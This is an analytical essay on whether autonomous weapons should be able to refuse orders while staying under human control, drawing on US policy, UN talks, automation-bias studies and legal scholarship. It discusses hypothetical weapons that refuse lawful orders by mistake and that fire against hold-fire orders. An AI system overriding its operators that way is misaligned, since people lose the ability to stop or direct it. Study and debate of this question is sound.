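# Can autonomous weapons be both ethical and under human control?

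## The choice between a weapon that always obeys and one that can refuse

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The simplest are old. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, counts mines among them because a mine goes off when something in its surroundings triggers it and no person picks the victim. Newer ones use artificial intelligence to recognise their targets, and some have killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine in 2024, and that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Most of the argument about such weapons concerns how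 much control people must keep over them, and part of it concerns whether a weapon should ever be able to refuse an order.

Suppose an operator (the person who gives the weapon its orders, including a commander) orders an armed drone to destroy a rocket launcher in a walled yard. The order is based on a photograph taken that morning. As the drone approaches, its camera picks up children in a school playground on the other side of the wall, but nobody at the control station has noticed them.

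A weapon that never refuses carries out every valid order it can, so it attacks the launcher. Its makers may have designed it to flag the playground on the operator's screen, and the operator may then call off the attack. If the operator doesn't, the drone fires. Only the people who give the orders can protect the children, either through their commands or through limits they set before launch.

A weapon that can refuse checks an order against higher-ranking rules. If it finds a conflict, it holds its fire and reports the reason. Some designs let the operator override the refusal by command, while others make the refusal a veto, which the operator cannot override.

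Schools do stand next to military targets, and on 28 February 2026 missiles hit an elementary school beside a base in Minab, Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. According to the preliminary findings of a US military investigation, reported by The New York Times (2026), American forces had been striking the base, which the school building once belonged to, and hit the school through a targeting mistake, possibly because of outdated data. Yet the school was easy to find, because a wall painted with murals divided it from the base and photographs of its pupils had been online for years, as Reuters found in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

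The missile was a Tomahawk, which flies to a target that people have chosen, so the Minab strike doesn't test either design. It does show the kind of error a weapon would have to detect in order to refuse. The ability to refuse helps only when the weapon has better information than the order was based on. A weapon with a good camera and a rule about schools might have detected what the planners missed. It might equally have stored the planners' old map, classified the building as part of the base and struck it.

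### Holland Michel's choice

In *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, August 2024), Arthur Holland Michel, who writes on military technology, asks whether "killer robots" should be allowed to disobey orders. In his account, militaries can either show that a weapon that always obeys can still be ethical, or "engineer a safe right-to-refuse while keeping humans in the loop".

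Holland Michel starts from a claim that defenders of autonomous weapons often make, that sensors and software will one day tell civilians from soldiers more reliably than a tired or frightened person can. He argues that better perception protects civilians only if the machine can refuse to fire. If the drone detects the children and fires anyway, detecting them has not protected them. Some opponents of these weapons reason similarly. Amnesty International objects to them partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, as Holland Michel notes in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (2026).

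The argument has a gap, though, because perception can also protect people through the operator. The drone transmits the picture, and a person looks at it and calls off the strike. This requires a radio link, enough time, and an attentive operator. Where all three are present, a weapon that never refuses but has a good camera may do as well as one that can refuse. Where the enemy jams the link or the attack is over in seconds, nobody can act on what the camera picked up, and Holland Michel's point applies fully.

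### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack, so the drone over the yard would wait for approval. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the drone would fire unless somebody intervened. Many of the guns that defend ships against incoming missiles can work this way, because the missiles may come too fast for a person to approve each shot. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks by itself without supervision. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then dives into a target), seems to fit that description. It can reportedly choose and attack targets without any operator control, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

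Strictly, a weapon that waits for approval is not autonomous. The Pentagon's term for roughly that arrangement is "semi-autonomous". But the difference often lies in the orders rather than the hardware. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can execute a whole mission by itself. Just Security notes that Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, while the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each target. A military could remove that requirement by changing its procedures. The argument about refusal therefore covers both weapons that attack by themselves and weapons that could but for now wait for approval.

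Holland Michel's second option combines a weapon that can refuse with a human in the loop. The two are compatible because the drone can fire only if the operator approves and it finds no conflict with its rules. Either the person or the machine can stop the attack, but neither can carry it out alone. The operator can still prevent a strike but, at least for the moment, can't compel one. A good part of the dispute is whether human control has to include the power to compel. Official standards leave room for argument on this point. The draft text before the UN's expert group in 2026 requires human judgement and control, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep that requirement.

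### What could outrank an order

A weapon refuses an order when it declines to carry it out because doing so would break a higher-ranking rule or goal. Holland Michel defines refusal in much the same way in his 2026 essay. This definition doesn't specify which rules a weapon should have. The Conversation's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"* describes a robot that may refuse any instruction that could cause harm. That rule is sensible for a kitchen robot, but a weapon that followed it could refuse every order, since its orders are meant to cause harm. A weapon needs rules that specify which harm a military may do.

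The main body of such rules is international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules come up often in this debate, and the ICRC explains what each requires.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Wounded or surrendering soldiers are protected too. In the example, the launcher is a lawful target but the school is not.

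Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A strike on a launcher next to a school may well be lawful at night, when the building is empty. It may not be lawful at eleven in the morning, when the school is in use, though this also depends partly on whether the launcher is about to fire on a town or has been out of order for a week.

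Precautions are the steps that attackers must take, as far as practicable, to spare civilians. They must check that the target is what they think it is and choose the weapon and method that will do civilians the least harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues in *Iran* that the United States' use of outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

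Refusal fits most naturally with the duty to cancel an attack, which applies up to the last moment, when the drone may be the only thing close enough to detect the children. Proportionality is harder for a weapon to assess. A camera can detect a playground but not how much destroying the launcher would help the campaign that day, and harm can only be judged "excessive" relative to that benefit. The ICRC goes further and holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, that they cannot delegate this judgement to a machine process, and that a technical safeguard in the weapon does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions. On that view, a weapon's refusal could back up the operator's judgement, but an operator could not launch a doubtful attack and rely on the weapon to decide whether it was lawful.

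In addition to following the law, militaries set rules of engagement, which are their own orders on when and how their forces may use force. These rules vary by country and operation, and they can be stricter than the law. For example, a commander might forbid every strike within half a kilometre of a school, however valuable the target. Such a rule is far easier to put into software than proportionality, because the weapon needs only the target's position and an up-to-date map. It is also cruder and would block some strikes that the law permits.

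### Two kinds of disobedience

A weapon can disobey by not firing when the operator tells it to fire, or by attacking against a hold-fire order, which is an order to stop an attack or not to begin one. Holland Michel's choice would allow only the first kind of disobedience, though people who hear of a robot with a right to refuse orders may well think of the second.

There are good reasons to distinguish a weapon that can refuse to fire from one that can refuse to hold its fire. A drone that wrongly holds its fire leaves its target intact. People may die as a result, as when a ship's defensive gun declines to shoot at a real missile, but armies have always had to plan for weapons that fail to go off. A drone that fires despite a hold-fire order carries out a strike that no person wants, perhaps one that the operator has just forbidden because children are nearby. It also removes the safeguard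 on which most proposals for regulation rely, which is a person's ability to stop the weapon. The ICRC holds that designers must make it possible for the user to intervene and deactivate the weapon in good time, since otherwise the user cannot meet the legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack.

A weapon's right to refuse an order to fire does not require a right to fire when ordered to hold, and including the latter would make the proposal much harder to defend. One could invent a case for it, such as a hold-fire order that leaves a town open to an incoming rocket. The proposal does need some assurance that allowing the first kind of refusal won't also allow the second. Carelessly built software that can rank a rule above an order to fire might also rank a rule above an order to hold. A mechanism that can only block attacks and never start one would avoid this in theory.

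A weapon that does not fire when ordered may have malfunctioned, been unable to fire, or refused, and these cases can look the same to the operator. A drone with a broken release catch has malfunctioned, while one that has run out of fuel or lost its signal is unable to carry out the order. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) makes these distinctions for machines in general. It separates malfunction from deliberate non-compliance, and also sets apart cases where the machine has no real choice because it cannot do the task, such as a household robot with an empty battery.

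The roboticists Briggs and Scheutz describe five tests that a robot can run in sequence before it accepts a command. It checks whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now, whether its role obliges it to obey this person, and whether the action would break a norm. If the answer to any of the first three is no, the weapon is unable to comply. If the answer to the fourth is no, the person had no authority to give the order, and even a weapon that never refuses should ignore it, since it owes obedience only to valid orders. Only declining an order because it would break a norm counts as refusal. An operator cannot tell these cases apart by watching, so Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine built to refuse must also give its reasons. If a drone stops because it is out of fuel, the operator can send another, but if it stops because it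 has found a school, the operator should think again before doing so.

One sort of error falls between these categories. If the camera mistakes a warehouse for a school and the drone holds its fire, the rule worked as intended but the perception was wrong. This is a false refusal, in which the weapon refuses a lawful order. The opposite error is a missed refusal, in which the weapon carries out an order it should have refused, perhaps because the camera did not detect children under an awning. A designer can usually make one of these errors rarer by accepting more of the other. A weapon that never refuses makes neither error in this sense, but only because it leaves the task of catching bad orders entirely to people, who also make errors.

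Holland Michel's choice therefore leaves open whether anyone can build either design and, if someone claims to have done so, how others could know that it works. The second question may be harder to answer, because a weapon that can refuse and one that cannot will behave the same way on a test range with lawful orders and clear targets.

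## What keeping a human in the loop requires

Holland Michel's second option keeps a human in the loop, but few official texts require this. There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, and the American policy on them, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a human in the loop. Its latest known version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons be designed to let their users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

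A person can exercise judgement over force without approving each attack. Suppose a captain switches on a ship's defensive gun for one hour, in an empty stretch of sea, against incoming missiles only. The captain has used judgement in setting those limits, and the gun then picks its own targets within them. The directive allows for this, since it sets out how officials may approve weapons that pick their own targets, and they could never approve such a weapon if a person had to approve every attack.

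When the revised directive came out, Michael Horowitz, the official then in charge of the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In June 2026 an official described the directive as keeping a human operator "in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but that phrase does not appear in the directive.

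### What the directive does demand

The directive mostly requires a review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the forces receive it. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover mines, although the ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons.

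The semi-autonomous category comes closest to keeping a human in the loop, but the operator's part can be small. The Department of Defense lets software find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided that the operator decides what to attack. The operator may select a whole group at once, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank wherever it appears. A homing missile that nobody can recall after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if its users take care that only the selected targets are likely to be in view when its seeker switches on.

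Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, that officials still picture the weapon as the thing that flies. Much of the target selection now happens earlier, in software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones. They want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any software that can select and engage targets without an operator. Their point also matters for human control. A person who approves the last item on a list drawn up by software is in the loop, but has had no say in what the software left off or why it included a particular building.

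The Pentagon has never explained which levels of judgement are "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to do so, and the Arms Control Association noted the same omission. The revision kept the 2012 wording. That wording is central to the American position at the United Nations (CNAS, 2023), so changing it would have had diplomatic consequences.

In a 2018 paper for UN experts, the American government argued that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon. That seems right, since a gun that shoots down missiles at sea needs less supervision than a drone that hunts people in a town. But this is at least as good a reason to write several standards as to write none. Without written standards, the officials who review a weapon decide for themselves how much human judgement it needs, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they decided well.

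### A stop the weapon must make by itself

One clause of the directive bears directly on refusal. Tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within limits, including those on time and area, that match its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The Department of Defense also lists this requirement among the points officials must verify before development.

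The drone sent against the rocket launcher in the walled yard has orders to search one square kilometre between 10:00 and 10:20, but a headwind delays it until 10:25. Nobody has told it to stop, and the operator may well still want the launcher destroyed. Under the clause, the drone must nevertheless break off or ask the operator whether to continue. American policy therefore already requires the machine to stop itself in limited circumstances.

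The stop is narrower than the refusal Holland Michel has in mind. The people who give the orders set the limits, so a drone that stops is following its order, not placing some other rule above it. Even a weapon that never refuses an order could comply, because an order that ran out at 10:20 is no longer valid at 10:25. But a drone inside its time and area limits would still fire despite the children in the playground, unless somebody had made their presence one of the constraints, for example by forbidding an attack with anyone unidentified within a hundred metres. With that constraint, the stop would protect the children about as well as a refusal would, provided the camera detected them.

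Other parts of the directive could support a broader reading. It incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for systems that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences". Its glossary defines unintended engagements to include any strike with unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A designer could cite these passages to justify either a drone that breaks off an attack when it detects children or one that only warns its operator.

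The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. A drone that stopped whenever it was unsure of a target would not meet that standard.

The clause has two weak points. First, a drone can stop at the edge of its area only if it can tell where the edge is, and an enemy may prevent that by jamming satellite navigation. Second, a weapon rushed to the front under the urgent-need waiver may skip the senior review, including the check that its design contains the stop. The weapon should still be able to break off by itself, because the waiver doesn't cover the policy paragraph that requires the stop.

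### The rewrite ordered in 2026

This describes the January 2023 text, which may not last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December there appears to be no public report of a new version, though the Pentagon could have issued one quietly.

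A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about a rapid rewrite. He asked what would offset the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

The memorandum asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and are "steerable" and "controllable". Controllability means that people can monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. The White House also wants to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable it or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum came a few months after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in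 fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's response unprecedented and coercive.

On a plain reading, the memorandum would prevent a manufacturer from adding its own refusal rules to a weapon. The government could still order a weapon that can refuse commands under rules the government wrote or approved. The two cases are easy to confuse because software refuses a soldier's command in both, but under government rules the armed forces would be limiting themselves rather than being limited by a company.

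Meanwhile, demand for such weapons is growing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to put its scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### Meaningful human control

Many other governments and most campaigners prefer a standard they call meaningful human control, which means that people must really govern each use of force. It has no agreed legal definition. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of possible rules from the UN's group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS), instead uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One delegation wanted to prohibit every system that allows for neither human judgement nor control, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks.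 The experts' chair told a preparatory meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the UN's published record of the meeting.

The report went to a UN arms conference in Geneva, which agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Around 100 countries had backed binding rules on a short timetable, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026).

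States have not defined the standard, so the fullest accounts of it come from researchers. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff and Richard Moyes call for predictable, reliable and transparent technology. They say its user must have accurate information about the intended outcome, how the weapon works and the place where it will operate. People must also be able to act and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable for the result.

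Meeting these conditions is not the same as being in the loop. An operator who approves the strike on the launcher from a photograph taken that morning is in the loop but lacks accurate information about the yard, so the control is not meaningful in Roff and Moyes's sense. The captain with the defensive gun is not in the loop but may meet all of their conditions, given a good radar picture, an empty sea and a switch that turns the gun off.

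In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

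On the tracking account, a drone's refusal to attack can be an exercise of human control. If its commanders want to spare children, a drone that detects the playground and breaks off is responding to their reasons, even though it disobeys the latest command, while one that attacks anyway is not. But it is hard to say whose reasons count. An operator may know about the children and still want the strike, while the commander who wrote the rules of engagement wanted no strikes near schools. The drone can't satisfy both, and calling its behaviour "human control" doesn't settle which of them it should follow.

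Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini address a more practical problem in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), namely that one level of control won't suit every weapon. They build on a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from most human control to least:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
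3. Software selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects the target and a person has a limited time to cancel the attack.
5. Software selects the target and attacks without any human involvement.

The third level is the ordinary human in the loop, and the fourth is a version of the human on the loop. Amoroso and Tamburrini choose the level according to what people need to do. A person must be able to stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, someone must be answerable for breaches of the law, and a moral agent, not a machine, should take decisions about human life and dignity. How much control this requires depends on what the weapon attacks, where, and how it works. A looser level may suffice for defensive guns that shoot at missiles, because they raise few questions of dignity and a person would have little time to approve their use. For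 everything else, Amoroso and Tamburrini would apply strict control by default, with exceptions only where states have agreed on them.

The important part of the proposal is its default, which keeps a new weapon under tight human control unless it fits an agreed exception. Those who want less control must argue for it. Directive 3000.09 also has looser rules for supervised defensive weapons, but its default for an unfamiliar weapon is a review by officials, who may approve it at the fifth level. A weakness of the Amoroso and Tamburrini model is that its categories are harder to apply in war than on paper. A gun that states have exempted for use at sea may end up guarding a harbour full of fishing boats, and the military that moves it there will usually decide for itself whether the exemption still applies.

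### How people respond to a machine's advice

The first three levels assume that the person who selects or approves a target will think about the decision. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, give some reason to doubt this.

In a classic study, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simple simulated aircraft and watch its gauges. Some also had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention and was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it wrongly told them to act, they did so about 65 per cent of the time, even though they knew the other instruments were fully reliable.

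Both errors could occur at the drone's control station. If the software doesn't flag the playground, the operator may not look for one, and if it marks the schoolyard as part of a base, the operator may accept the label. A weapon that warns its operator but never refuses can lead to the first error, since operators may come to treat the absence of a warning as clearance. A weapon that can refuse has much the same problem, because an operator who trusts it to refuse bad orders may check those orders less carefully.

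In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had participants play drone operators. Participants saw a quick series of aerial images, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether the people in it were enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by a drone strike.

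The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they changed their answers in most cases, and about two-thirds of the time in the second of the two experiments. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent before the advice to roughly 50 per cent after it, which is chance level. Making the robot more humanlike made only a modest difference.

The study probably overstates how readily trained crews would defer to a machine. The participants were not soldiers, they had only a faint memory to go on, and nobody told them that the robot was guessing. Deferring to a confident second opinion is not foolish in that position. Real targeting software also does better than chance, so an operator who followed it might make fewer mistakes overall than one who ignored it. But the human in the loop is there to catch the software's mistakes, so those cases matter more than the average.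 In Holbrook's experiments, people gave up their own correct answers in many of the cases where the robot was wrong. The result also somewhat weakens the case for refusal, because an operator who defers this readily would presumably defer to a false refusal too.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, the former official quoted above, and Lauren Kahn examined who is most prone to the bias. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, which the researchers described as more or less thoroughly prepared for the job. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect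 levelled off among those who knew most.

That pattern is awkward for armed forces because a short course on a new system could move its operators from distrust to overtrust. It also suggests that longer training would help. But the survey's respondents were members of the public. Operators might form a habit of approval over months of routine in which the software is nearly always right, and no survey would detect that habit.

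### Patriot and Minab

Two cases from war show people approving strikes that they should have stopped, and the part that software played differs greatly between them.

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire by itself or leave the decision to its crew. Its software classifies radar tracks as aircraft or various kinds of missile. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery received no valid identification signal from the jet, and the battery's crew believed they were under attack. On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

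Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, compares the two Patriot firings in *Army of None* (2018). In the first, the crew decided to fire. In the second, a false missile track appeared, the crew received an order to ready the launchers, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired. A human in the loop therefore did no better than a human on the loop. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

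Automation bias was only one cause. The identification equipment also failed, and the crew of the first battery had poor communications with the rest of the force. The software applied fixed criteria and was not modern AI, but it supplied the mistaken classification on which the crew acted. A right to refuse would not have helped if the weapon had judged the order by the same classification, because a missile heading for the battery is clearly a lawful target. The weapon would have needed an independent source of information.

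The public record does not show whether an AI system proposed the school in Minab as a target, ranked it or had nothing to do with it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The witnesses may be right, but Minab is not yet evidence for their warning. If outdated data caused the mistake, as the preliminary findings suggest it may have, the planners could have made it without any software.

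### Two meanings of control

People on both sides of the argument about refusal say they want human control, but they often mean different things by it. It can mean that nothing fires without human consent, or that the weapon does whatever the human decides. The difference matters only when the weapon refuses an operator's order.

The drone over the yard shows that a weapon can be under human control in the sense of consent but not obedience, or the reverse. Suppose it needs the operator's approval to fire and can also refuse. If it refuses because it has detected the children, the operator still has control in the sense of consent, because the drone has not fired without approval. Control in the sense of obedience has failed, at least until the operator overrides the refusal, if the design permits that. Now suppose the drone never refuses and searches the area by itself for launchers. It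 does what its operator decided, but nobody has approved the particular attack it makes.

Minab met both standards, as far as the public findings go, because people had chosen the target. This is a reason to treat Roff and Moyes's condition about accurate information as separate from either meaning, since neither consent nor obedience protects anyone when the information is false.

The official texts differ in whether they emphasize consent or obedience. Most campaigning for meaningful human control stems from the fear that machines will kill without anyone's decision, which is a worry about consent. In its 2018 paper, the American government emphasized machines that help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, which is closer to obedience. Directive 3000.09 also refers to those intentions, but the powers it expressly secures for operators are mostly powers to switch a weapon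 off or end an attack. If a weapon cannot keep within its limits, the Department of Defense allows it either to request the operator's decision on whether to continue or to end the attack without one.

The 2026 memorandum favours obedience more strongly, since it requires AI to respect the chain of command. But the White House defines the chain of command as the line of people through whom authority runs "to accomplish a lawful objective". A defender of refusal could argue that, under this definition, a drone that declines an unlawful strike respects the chain of command. An opponent could answer that the definition lets the people in the chain, not the drone, decide what is lawful.

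There is a good argument for treating consent as the more basic of the two. Rules on human control exist chiefly to prevent killings that no person chose, and a weapon that holds its fire does not itself kill anyone. The counterargument is that other weapons may kill people in the meantime. A ship's crew under missile attack depends on a gun that fires when ordered to, and has perhaps ten seconds to respond if it doesn't. But a planned strike on a launcher that has not moved since morning can often wait for someone to check the target again, unless the launcher is about to fire.

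The case for obedience is strong for some weapons and fairly weak for others, and Amoroso and Tamburrini found the same for human approval. Their scale measures only how closely a person must be involved before the weapon attacks. A military that wanted weapons able to refuse would need a second scale for how far the operator may compel each kind of weapon to fire, and the two scales would sometimes rank weapons differently. The defensive gun needs little approval and a great deal of obedience, whereas a drone sent against a target next to a school probably needs a great deal of approval and little obedience.

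## The soldier's duty to disobey, applied to a machine

Soldiers must generally obey lawful commands, and in Britain a member of the forces who disobeys one can go to prison for up to ten years. But customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, gives every combatant a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. Much of the case for weapons that can refuse orders starts from that duty.

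### Which orders a soldier must disobey

The word "manifestly" limits the duty considerably. It covers orders that a person of ordinary understanding would at once recognise as criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Canada's code of conduct describes such an order as one that "shocks the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person". Nobody expects soldiers, who are not lawyers, to work out whether destroying a bridge would do excessive harm to the people who depend on it.

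A soldier on trial for carrying out an unlawful order may plead superior orders, meaning that a superior commanded the act. According to Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), some national courts always accept this plea, some accept it if the soldier believed the order was lawful, and some accept it only if that belief was reasonable. American military law takes the last approach, so the plea fails if the accused knew the order was unlawful or if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, accepts the plea only if the soldier had a legal obligation to obey, the soldier did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

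The law does less to protect a soldier who refuses an order. A 1973 draft of Additional Protocol I, the main modern treaty on protecting civilians in war, would have barred states from punishing anyone who refused to commit a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions. The provision failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed. A soldier who refuses an order in the mistaken belief that it is unlawful may face a court-martial.

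States also differ on how far the duty reaches. In the United States, soldiers must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. The German military manual is broader and also covers orders that violate human dignity, are of no use for service, or that the soldier cannot reasonably be expected to carry out.

Grimal and Pollard illustrate the difference with two cases from the Iraq war. In 2006 First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy because he thought the war illegal. The American court treated the war's legality as a political question and would not let him argue it. He left the army with the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted a major who had refused to work on a NATO computing project that might have supported the same war. The court held that the war's legality was questionable and that the constitution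 protected the major's freedom of conscience.

Both men objected to taking part in a war at all, which is different from refusing to fire at a particular target. The German court also allowed the major to disobey but did not require it, and it did so to protect his conscience, which a weapon does not have. Grimal and Pollard accept this. Of the three usual reasons for refusing an order (conscience, self-preservation and preventing a wrong), they think only the last applies to a machine. The part of the German rule about orders of no use for service probably transfers most easily. A drone could apply it to an order to destroy a launcher that drove away an hour ago.

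### From precautions to refusal

The law of war places its duties on people and states, so a weapon cannot owe a duty to disobey. Grimal and Pollard instead base the case for refusal on commanders' duty to take precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I extends this duty to everything "feasible", meaning practicable given both humanitarian and military considerations. The United States has not joined the protocol, but customary law imposes the same duties.

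Suppose a commander has two missiles and only one can check for civilians on arrival. Grimal and Pollard argue that choosing the other could breach Article 57, because using the one that checks is practicable and would spare lives. They allow exceptions, such as an infantryman with two grenades, only one of which can assess the risk to civilians before it detonates, who may save that one for the crowded town ahead. National doctrine would affect how often commanders had to use such weapons, because American manuals require reasonable precautions while German ones require commanders to verify every target.

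Grimal and Pollard conclude that a machine able to make these assessments "must also be capable of saying 'no.'" This doesn't follow from Article 57 alone. As with Holland Michel's argument, a warning may work as well as a refusal where a person has the time and the radio link to respond. A commander who checked the missile's picture would have verified the target. They also doubt that using such a machine would reduce the commander's duty, which fits the ICRC's position that people must judge whether an attack is lawful.

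### Robot rules of engagement

Grimal and Pollard call their proposed test "robot rules of engagement". Several programs examine an order, each with a single task. They could run on the weapon itself or at a headquarters, and the system can block force but never authorise it.

If the drone sent against the launcher in the walled yard used this test, the first program would check that the order came from its operator. Three more would then run in a continuous loop to check whether the launcher is a military target, whether the civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the attackers had taken all practicable precautions. A further stage would compare the order with other treaties, national manuals and the rules of engagement, and look for signs that the operator was acting out of revenge or fear.

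If any check failed, the machine would respond with one of three kinds of refusal. In a "passive" refusal, it reports its findings to the operator and allows a similar order. In an "active" refusal, it rejects the order immediately but still allows similar ones. In a "preventative" refusal, it rejects the order and blocks similar ones. If every check succeeded, the order would go ahead, and the checks would repeat as long as necessary.

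Dividing the work into stages suits authentication, which even a weapon that never refuses orders needs, but it suits the later stages less well. Grimal and Pollard assume that programmers can assign numerical values to people and objects, and that proportionality then becomes a calculation. But people who agree on every fact about a strike may still disagree on whether the harm is excessive. The last stage combines several tasks, since it covers a whole body of law as well as the operator's motives. Grimal and Pollard do not explain how a program would detect that revenge motivated an order if the order were worded like any other.

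The flowchart in their law journal article on preventing human error also contains a mistake. The proportionality step tests whether the value of the target is excessive in relation to the military advantage, when the legal test is whether the civilian harm is excessive. A "no" then leads to refusal and a "yes" leads to the next step. Grimal and Pollard plainly meant the opposite, and their text states the law correctly, but a programmer who followed the chart would build a weapon that refused for the wrong reason.

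### Four scenarios

Grimal and Pollard test their rules on four cases, and only the last involves nuclear weapons. The first is an anti-personnel mine, which goes off when someone steps on it or catches its tripwire. It has no means of refusing, and people make every judgement about its use before they lay it.

In the second case, a fighter pilot in a dogfight decides to fire a missile. The checks would usually confirm the pilot's decision, but they might reveal that falling debris could hit troops on the ground whom the pilot had missed in bad weather. The machine would then refuse in one of the two ways that let the pilot give the order again. The fight might move too fast to allow for the stage that covers rules of engagement. Grimal and Pollard concede that the checks could slightly increase the pilot's own risk.

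They add that such checks might have stopped the American warship Vincennes from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, because the airliner was sending an identification signal. That is plausible, but the same check would not have helped in 2003, when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, because the battery received no valid signal from the jet.

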